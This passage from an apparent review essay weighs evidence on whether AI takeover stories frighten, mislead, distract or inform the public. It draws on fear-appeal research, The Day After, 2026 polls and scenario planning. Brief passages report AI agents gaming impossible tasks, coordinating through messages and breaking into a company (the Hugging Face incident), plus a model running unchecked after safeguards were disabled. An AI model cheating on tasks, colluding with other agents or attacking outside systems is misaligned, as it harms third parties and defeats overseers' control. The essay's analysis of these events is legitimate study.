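A later meta-analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), separated the two parts of efficacy. It combined 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found a similar overall effect of 0.31. Messages that said the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference. Only one of the experiments varied the two kinds of statement independently, so their separate effects aren't settled.

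There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, where people can usually protect themselves. A tetanus vaccination, for example, protects whoever gets it, regardless of what other people do. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from an AI takeover. They can write to a politician, join a campaign or vote, but these actions only help if many other people take them too. They also have to be repeated, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-off actions.

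Fear appeals seem to work best when they tell people that the proposed remedy works. A doctor can truthfully say this about the tetanus vaccine, but nobody can say it as confidently about a treaty to slow AI down, since nobody has tried one. An honest communicator would have to qualify the claim heavily. Exaggerating the danger makes this worse, because someone who believes that takeover is certain has no reason to think any remedy would work.

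In both analyses, the category closest to AI is messages about the environment or society, but their estimates differ. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 from 13 samples, close to the overall average. Bigsby and Albarracín found 0.06 from 11, close to zero. With so few experiments, it would be unwise to rely on either number.

### A hundred million viewers

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States that mostly follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas. According to Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, about 100 million people watched, more than had watched any previous television film. It is probably the best precedent for a mass-audience film about AI takeover, because it too depicted a disaster that hadn't happened, that might kill almost everybody, and that no ordinary viewer could prevent alone.

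Almost everyone with an opinion expected the audience to react strongly. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties to recruit supporters, and the publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and doctors in one anti-nuclear group cleared their schedules for the following day.

The hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. Some people were badly shaken, including someone in Houston who nearly passed out and a ten-year-old girl who phoned a Washington station, apparently after watching alone. But Overpeck found that many news stories opened with distraught viewers even when they later described just as many calm ones. Anyone who judged the public's reaction by the first paragraph would have overestimated how frightened people were.

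Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random national telephone surveys before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Opinions about policy hardly changed, including views of nuclear war and American weapons. The only surprise was that people rallied to President Reagan, whose policies the film's supporters had hoped it would undermine.

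For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, had less wish to survive one, and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Schofield and Pavelchak describe these reactions as depressive. Yet people were also more likely to say they intended to join activities against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

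Under Witte's model, a frightened audience that feels less effective should turn away from the subject, which makes the rise in intentions hard to explain. The rise was only in intentions, though, and many people who intend to join a campaign never do.

The film may also have made viewers' beliefs about survival more accurate by making them gloomier. In the early 1980s, a senior defense official claimed that people could survive a nuclear war by digging a hole and covering it with doors and dirt, provided there were enough shovels. Anyone who stopped believing this after the film was more frightened but also better informed. If a survey measured only fear, this change would look like harm.

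Many of the changes appeared in people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and argument around it contributed to its impact. That makes it hard to separate the effect of the burning cities on screen from that of the weeks of magazine covers and debates. A controversial film about AI would create the same problem for researchers, because people who didn't see it would still have heard about it.

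There is less evidence about how long any of this lasted. Six months later, *The New York Times* reported what a few high school students from the New York and Chicago areas remembered. One thought the film had something to do with how much the nuclear issue would matter in voting that autumn. Another called it a "flop" that friends had stopped discussing after a few days. In a master's thesis, Powell looks at the decade's surveys and finds that the expectation of imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* appeared. The film doesn't seem to have reversed the decline.

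### The viewer at Camp David

Some people think the film changed history through its effect on Reagan. He watched a tape at Camp David more than a month before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October 1983, he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, says the film almost surely helped hasten the end of the Cold War. But Gizmodo interprets Reagan's diary differently, saying he thought the film vindicated a tough policy towards the Soviet Union.

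Reagan's next actions better support the second reading, at least in the short run. Two days after the broadcast, he said that the film had told people nothing new and that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for the government's existing policy. Overpeck reports that Reagan kept insisting on new missiles in Europe and sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield he had announced in March, long before seeing the film. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy, and more than a year passed before the two countries returned to arms talks.

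The film might still have contributed to a slower change of mind. But Reagan had other reasons to worry that autumn. The Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. Reagan's diary entry shows that the film upset him, but not how much it mattered compared with these events.

Reagan was also an unusual viewer because, as president, he could do something about nuclear war. In Witte's terms he had high efficacy, and fear did lead him to act, but he did more of what the administration already wanted. A television news program interviewed two ordinary families, one in favour of a nuclear freeze and one in favour of deterrence. Both thought the film was against deterrence and, like the administration, both kept the opinions they had started with.

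### Climate fear

The 2004 climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* shows the Gulf Stream shutting down and a new ice age arriving abruptly. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed British filmgoers about how the film affected their views of climate change. At least in the short term, viewers became more concerned, and many said they wanted to act. But they also thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely than they had thought before seeing the film, and they had trouble separating its science from its fiction.

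The film made people more worried but lowered their estimate of the danger, a combination that neither side of the argument about takeover stories expects. Perhaps an implausible disaster makes the real one seem implausible by association.

Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reached a similarly mixed conclusion about pictures in 2009. In their studies, frightening images of climate change attracted attention but were generally poor at getting people personally involved, while images connected to everyday life did better. The meta-analyses don't support the common claim that this work proves fear doesn't work. But the studies concern a danger that individuals can't avert alone, so they may be a better guide to AI than experiments on vaccination.

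As of late 2026, no published study seems to have measured people's distress, fatalism and actions before and after they encountered a story about AI catastrophe, then followed them long enough to see which effects lasted. Surveys show that the public is worried about AI, but their results don't separate the effect of stories from that of news, job losses or the Hugging Face break-in. A study that did so would not be very hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to a dramatized story, a plain account of the same claims, or something unrelated, and ask them some months later what they believed and what they had done. Until somebody does this, it is a guess whether takeover stories make the public fatalistic or rouse it to act.

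### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams reports that the suspect had told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably lead to human extinction. Abrams also describes a manifesto that listed AI leaders to kill.

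Abrams argues that apocalyptic language about AI may be making such violence more common, because ordinary rules seem not to matter to people who believe the end is near, so they accept greater risks and support more extreme action. Abrams finds this pattern in the Islamic State and among white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Examples closer to the AI debate are Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted almost 20 years, and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams wants companies to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism".

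The mechanism is plausible, and the suspect's reported words fit it. But a list of violent people who had apocalyptic beliefs can't show how often such beliefs lead to violence, because it leaves out everyone who held them and hurt nobody. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said we are living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone. *The Day After* showed about as many people the destruction of their country, and Overpeck records reactions such as phone calls, candlelit vigils and arguments.

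We also can't tell from one attack what would have happened without the rhetoric. The attacker might have found another cause. Kaczynski's bombing campaign ended decades before the first documentaries about ChatGPT, so violence against technology can occur without stories about AI.

None of this proves Abrams wrong, because an effect too small for any ordinary experiment to detect could still get somebody killed. If a message reached 100 million people and pushed one in ten million of them into violence, there would be ten attackers.

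Abrams's examples of apocalyptic language include Anthropic's warning about "humans losing control over AI systems" and Altman's own statement to a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong". Both are fairly restrained, and neither is a dramatized story. If sentences like these encourage violence, the problem is the warning itself, and removing a story's characters and turning point wouldn't solve it. Abrams also doesn't establish where the suspect's beliefs came from. The source might have been a film, a podcast, a technical argument or the speeches of the people on the list.

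Abrams concludes that the discussion should be based on "facts and not fear", but some facts are frightening. People can misuse a true warning. If a newspaper reports that a factory is poisoning a river and a reader sets fire to the manager's house, the arson is a crime, but the report is still true, and without it people would have kept drinking the water.

That reply is a better defense of accurate warnings than of exaggerated ones. A newspaper that exaggerated by saying the river would certainly kill the whole town would bear some responsibility for what a desperate reader did next. The suspect reportedly told the podcast that AI would "likely" end the human race, while Abrams says the manifesto treats humanity's destruction as impending. Burning down an executive's house wouldn't stop anyone from training the next model, but someone who thinks that disaster is certain and lawful action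 is useless has fewer reasons to hold back than someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance and that governments might still reduce it. No experiment has tested whether that difference matters to people who are already considering violence, but it's a reason for storytellers to avoid portraying doom as certain.

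## Whether takeover stories displace present harms or advertise AI companies

Even an accurate takeover story that is no more frightening than the facts could cause harm by drawing attention away from problems AI has already created. It could also help AI companies by making their products seem enormously powerful. Critics made both complaints in September 2026, after a young researcher's resignation brought the idea of extinction by AI to a huge audience.

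### The September warnings

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes two Anthropic employees who backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

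The next day the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. When he agreed that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "Wow… oh my God". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that this was all she could manage. That is unfair to her, because the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) shows that she then asked how AI could kill everyone. Hinton said it wasn't worth speculating, but she pressed him until he mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and AI causing chaos just by talking to people.

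Ball (2026) makes a better case against CNN in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. CNN's interviewer asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, and he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which was serious but far from extinction. Ball thinks the obvious next question was whether he had anything more. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10%, either. Fortune also wrongly stated in a headline that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

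These interviews contained almost no story. They relied mostly on a number and the speaker's reputation, so the complaints about them apply to extinction warnings in general, dramatized or not.

### Whether one worry pushes out another

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors said in 2023 that talk of imagined digital minds diverts attention from existing harms, and Bareis and colleagues make a similar argument in their review. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers can test this claim. If it is right, people who read about extinction should end up less worried about bias, job loss or misinformation than people who don't.

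Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group in each experiment saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

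Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first experiment that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
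| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers in the last three rows is negative, though all six should be if extinction headlines displaced other worries. In February, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

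The one drop, of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in May, narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few large differences will occur by chance. The drop didn't reappear in June, but the June estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a small fall is still possible. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

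The essay *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes said more carefully, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, which isn't much like watching a two-hour film or following a month of alarming news.

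Polls from the autumn of 2026 give a rough idea of how the month of news affected people's worries. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that in mid-October 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 54% that it would increase inequality, while only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, against 33% more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. People were still worried about present harms, though without a control group we can't tell whether they would otherwise have worried more.

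### Front pages, lawmakers and blame

Even if takeover stories make people more worried about both extinction and job losses, they could still take news coverage and parliamentary time away from present harms. Some critics have this kind of displacement in mind. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords view that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings can't show whether this happens. Researchers would have to count, for example, how many articles or parliamentary questions dealt with biased algorithms before and after Coxon's posts, and compare the change with the earlier trend.

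It's unclear what such a count would find, because a dramatic warning can also draw more reporters to the whole subject. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covered one poll on extinction and another on AI's environmental impact. In the second, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about the environment, up from about half in 2025.

Ball also worries that the coverage shifts blame from the company to its model. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, accidentally left a route to the internet, and could have shut the model down at any time if its staff had been paying attention. This criticism applies particularly to dramatized stories, because a machine makes a better villain than a badly configured network.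 But people can warn about AI without excusing the companies. Coxon, for example, named both of his employers and accused them of acting irresponsibly.

### Whether extinction gets people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) criticize extinction warnings for failing to rouse the public. They want rules that would prevent a catastrophe, but think campaigners should win support for those rules by talking about jobs and children.

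In June 2025, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The researchers sorted respondents into twenty groups by their answers to 15 questions and recommended two as especially receptive. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, join protests more than most people, and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything in their jobs. "World Guardians" are richer and slightly older, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about their own work.

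That October they also tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the strongest and weakest in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. A very short story about someone whose AI therapist made them "doubt what's even real anymore" also did badly, and it lowered the average for the mental health messages.

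This method only ranks messages against each other. If five themes would each persuade 30% of people to sign a petition and extinction would persuade 20%, extinction would come last but still be worth mentioning. The test also relied on participants' answers about what would make people act, and didn't measure whether anyone did.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings produced no mass mobilization. They cite polls, which stayed flat, and Google searches, which showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until August 2025, when news of a teenager's suicide linked AI to a harm that parents could imagine. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and can't relate warnings of AI takeover to their own experience, but acknowledge that nobody has tested whether these explanations apply to AI.

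Their claim was reasonable when they published it in November 2025, but it looks weaker now. In a Politico poll taken days after Coxon resigned, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models, while 31% wanted to continue. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports another September poll, in which 69% had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and appeared at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who disagrees with him on most other issues. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but stayed about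 the same among conservatives, at 44%.

Answering a poll isn't the same as mobilizing, and three months is too short to call anything lasting. The events of that autumn also partly support the advice to be concrete. As Ball points out, extinction warnings much like Coxon's had been around for years, but Coxon's came weeks after AI agents had broken into a company. Meanwhile, Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that one of the biggest AI issues in the midterm elections was data center construction, which people opposed mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

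### Extinction as a sales pitch

The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, thinks the whole news cycle served the AI industry. In his view, doomsday talk exaggerates what the software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect the big companies, and distracts people from corruption. But Bode adds his own exaggeration when he describes Coxon as believing that software has "gone sentient". The posts that news reports quoted were about hacking, power and resources.

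Marcus mostly supports *AI 2027*'s aim of getting people to act, but calls such scenarios "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise huge sums if investors think AGI is close. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings also promote AI, "intentional or not", because a technology that could wipe out civilization sounds capable of handling work emails.

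A warning can make money even if that wasn't the reason for giving it. There is decent evidence about Coxon's motives. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that Anthropic employees had to stay six months for their shares to vest and that he left after four. Bode says Coxon had already made a small fortune, but that wouldn't give him a reason to give up more. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he also suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which someone trying to sell them would be unlikely to suggest. Ball calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself" but accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He also traces the story through Bostrom's 2014 book, which came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the industry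 didn't invent the story, though it may have amplified it.

The companies' motives are harder to judge. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on that month's Politico poll, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety concerns. Fortune reports that Anthropic was preparing for its own share sale when Coxon resigned. Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. It is reasonable to be suspicious when a company's leaders warn of disaster and also pay to avoid rules, but less reasonable to extend that suspicion to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

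To show that the warnings work as advertising, someone would have to find that investors or customers pay more because of them. Researchers could give investors two descriptions of the same company, one with an extinction warning and one without, and ask what they would pay for a stake. Marcus, Serazio and Ball offer no such evidence, and some of Serazio's research suggests otherwise, at least for customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. The companies' commercials offer help with tasks such as organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter.

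If the September warnings were advertising aimed at the public, they seem to have built support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Investors may react differently, since they may still expect a product to be profitable even if it frightens voters.

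A warning can be true and still be good advertising. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from talking about fires, but fires are a real danger. Marcus seems to accept this, since Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account exaggerated about timing but "disconcerting (and plausible)".

### The race with China

Marcus also thinks *AI 2027* speeds up the race its authors want to slow. He argues that its plot, which is built around conflict between the United States and China, confirms the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest. Vance did bring up the scenario in an interview when discussing competition with China. But the Trump administration was already keen to win that race, and one interview doesn't show that the scenario changed anything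 the administration did.

Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either, because a politician could find support for faster development or for safety, depending on which poll question they quote. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China, although they also want development to slow down. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

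Warnings about takeover can also be arguments against racing. Coxon objected to companies using fear of China as a reason to hurry, and told Fox News that Trump could make "a good solid deal" with Beijing. *AI 2027* includes both China's theft of America's best AI, which gives a hawk a reason to go faster, and the winner's loss of control over its own AI, which gives both governments a reason to talk, so a vice president who read it could draw either conclusion.

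## The case for telling vivid stories

Premise 3 of the case against takeover stories is that plainer explanation informs people just as well. Defenders of stories doubt this for three reasons. They think a vivid story gets people to attend to a risk they would otherwise ignore, that it helps people understand how a catastrophe could happen, and that writing the story exposes weaknesses in plans to prevent the catastrophe. Someone could accept any one of these reasons and reject the other two.

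### Attention

Stories can attract a large audience, as the 100 million viewers of *The Day After* showed. Plain explanations also have to compete with them. Dahlstrom (2014) points out in *Using narratives and storytelling to communicate science with nonexpert audiences* that people without scientific training get most of their science information from the mass media, which already favour stories.

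In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues tested whether vividness makes people worry more about AI. They wrote short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. In the United States, Britain and Australia, 1,794 people each read one version and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. Concern rose after both versions, but more after the one about a single victim.

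Readers also rated the single-victim versions as more vivid. (One chart's caption reverses this, apparently by mistake.) Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, the type of victim made no detectable difference, so they concluded that vividness explained the effect. That is plausible, but they didn't vary vividness separately, and people who are more worried for some other reason might also call a story more vivid. The statistics had already worried people, and the extra concern was small, at 0.06 on the researchers' scale.

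Making people more concerned doesn't always make their beliefs more accurate. Reading about a victim would have moved someone who already overestimated the danger of deepfakes further from the truth. Ward and colleagues say they aren't judging whether more concern is good, and they warn in a footnote that stories can be too vivid. They think the television series *Chernobyl* may have been too vivid about nuclear power.

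Most of their stories were about harms that had already been in the news. The exception, a hypothetical story about one victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the most compelling. That is encouraging for people who write about future dangers, but a single poisoning is much easier to picture than humanity losing control of its affairs. For risks on that scale, the researchers' own example of a vivid message is an explanation with no victim, scene or ending. They suggest telling people that AI systems able to do human work could earn money and rent more hardware, and so quickly grow to a "population" of billions.

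We also can't learn much about attention from the study. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays them to take part in research, so the participants read whatever they were given. If they had come across the two versions on their phones at home, they might have skipped both.

Research on other subjects moderately supports telling stories. *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, cites several meta-analyses in which stories moved people's beliefs, intentions and behaviour towards the story's point of view. Studies disagree on whether stories do this better than statistics. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* lists two reviews that favour stories, and an experiment and a meta-analysis that favour statistics.

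The medium may also matter. *Vaccine communication*, a 2026 review, describes a meta-analysis of health messages in which stories had a small effect overall. Audio and video stories changed attitudes and behaviour, but printed ones had no significant effect. If AI is similar, a documentary about takeover will persuade more people than the text of *AI 2027*. The review also describes an experiment on HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, in which a message with both a story and statistics made people feel more at risk than either did alone. So communicators may not have to choose between stories and statistics.

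### Understanding

Some people follow the abstract argument but can't picture a catastrophe. Hinton's interviewer on *Newsnight*, for example, asked how extinction would happen.

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, as its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes. The first script told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about. Many were horrified, and warnings about future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering.

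This is suggestive, but the firm's memo contains no figures, and the new script changed two things at once. It replaced an appeal to authority with a story, and a prediction with a real event. A single sentence saying that AI agents had broken into another company might have worked as well. Even a factual account can also remind people of the films that critics worry about. Participants began to mention *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood.

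A story might help people understand because of how it connects events. Dahlstrom says nonexperts find stories easier to understand and more interesting. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* says that a story, unlike a bulleted list, has events that happen in order and lead to one another, and someone who lives through them or tells us about them.

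A reader could believe that AI agents cheat on tests, can get around attempts to isolate them, can cooperate, and may attack outside companies, without seeing any connection between these claims. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in connects them. Some agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to cheat. Because they could leave messages for one another, hundreds of them joined the attack. A reader who has followed this can explain how a petty goal led to a serious break-in and see how people might have prevented it, such as by removing the impossible tasks or stopping the agents from leaving messages.

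All of that depends on explaining how each event causes the next, which a plain report can do as often as a thriller without making the agents into characters.

According to *Narrative-Based Environmental Education Improves Environmental Awareness and Environmental Attitudes in Children*, Dahlstrom argues that logical explanations of science work by deduction and stories by induction. A deductive explanation of takeover might start with a general claim, such as that training rewards high scores, and leave the reader to work out what a particular system would do. A story starts with the particular system, and the reader infers the general claim. That inference is often easier, but one case fits many general claims, so readers may pick the wrong one, as they can with the Turry story.

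A false chain of causes can also be as easy to follow as a true one. Dahlstrom and Scheufele (2018), in *(Escaping) the paradox of scientific storytelling*, call storytelling "agnostic to truth" and worry about how scientists can use it without losing credibility. According to *Confronting climate change in the age of denial*, they think it may be better to tell stories about how scientists find things out than to use stories simply to pass on conclusions. METR's investigation of the break-in would suit that approach.

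There is good evidence that people understand and remember stories better than essays, but less evidence that the story form is the reason. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 37 articles and about 33,000 people. On average, people scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on tests of memory and comprehension for stories than for essays, so the average person did better on a story than about 71% of people did on an essay. But essays tend to cover less familiar subjects and use harder words, so the same material might be difficult even as a story.

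The relevant comparison here is between a story and an essay with the same content. Only eight of the studies tried to match the content. Their average advantage for stories was about the same, at 0.57, but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 1.27, so the true figure could be zero or very large. Mar and colleagues also found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. In some of the experiments, essays did better.

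Picturing a danger also doesn't determine what people think should be done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after something goes wrong. In one experiment with 1,007 people, some wrote about having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made account on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

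Writing the personal story made the issue feel closer than reading the ready-made one did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Its effect on support for the relevant policies was much less consistent. Support for science funding was 0.16 higher than after reading the ready-made story, but only 0.10 higher than after unrelated writing, a difference that could have been chance. Support for satellite security was higher by 0.54 and 0.67 in the same two comparisons.

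In the science funding experiment, the people who knew least about the subject beforehand responded most strongly. That could matter for AI takeoff, which few people know much about. But neither experiment was about AI risk, and neither included a group that read a plain argument. They show that a story about your own life can feel closer than one about somebody else's, which is consistent with premise 3.

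### Planning

The third argument is that writing a story can help people find flaws in their own plans. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether everyone involved is still acting in their own interest. If the writer can't make the plan work in the scenario, the plan probably has a serious flaw.

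*AI 2027* can be used to test a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. By 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but it can't tell whether the AI is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain has to either carry on and risk losing control of the AI or stop and lose its lead. The law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma, because if the AI takes over the world, the company won't have to face a court. The team acknowledges that this objection depends on the scenario. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still exist, and the law might work well.

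The same questions can show that a slogan is empty. Suppose the United States beats China to AGI by a year. The writer Gwern, whom the team quotes, asks what America would do with that year. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, share the technology, or do nothing until China caught up. Someone writing a scenario has to choose what happens next, a choice people can avoid by saying only that America must win.

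The exercise also changed the team's own plans. While drafting the scenario that was to follow *AI 2027*, they wanted America and China to agree to pause before AI overtook human programmers. They realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they went back and added an earlier crash program to develop it, and they now give such a program a higher priority in real life.

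These benefits come from detail rather than drama. To test the liability law, a writer needs to know who has which AI, how far ahead they are and what they stand to lose. Scene-setting, such as a description of the chief executive's clothes, doesn't help. In a footnote, the team says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five scenarios from GO-Science, the British government's science office, was written for testing and developing policies. Its scenarios start from six major uncertainties about AI, combined in different ways.

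An exciting scene can even keep a writer from noticing a step that doesn't make sense. The AI Futures Project warns that writing a scenario can make people more confident while they are still confused about the parts they glossed over. The team also thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one scenario, so it recommends policies that would work in many possible futures. Writing a scenario in which a plan succeeds isn't enough to show that the plan is good.

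Another problem, raised by a reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post, is that every scenario assumes certain people have the authority to make decisions and others will obey them. If nobody could enforce a pause, a scenario in which everyone pauses doesn't test the policy, because it takes the hardest part for granted. Detail makes such an assumption easier to find, but only for readers who look for it.

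A voter can benefit from a better-tested policy without reading the scenario that improved it. So this argument gives planners a good reason to write detailed scenarios but gives communicators little reason to show dramatized ones to a general audience. The best reply is that drama gets powerful people to read scenarios, as happened when Vance read *AI 2027*, but this repeats the argument from attention.

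### Does plain explanation do as well?

Short plain arguments don't seem to change people's views much. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts showed each of about 570 Americans one of eleven arguments and asked, before and after, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll, 65% didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

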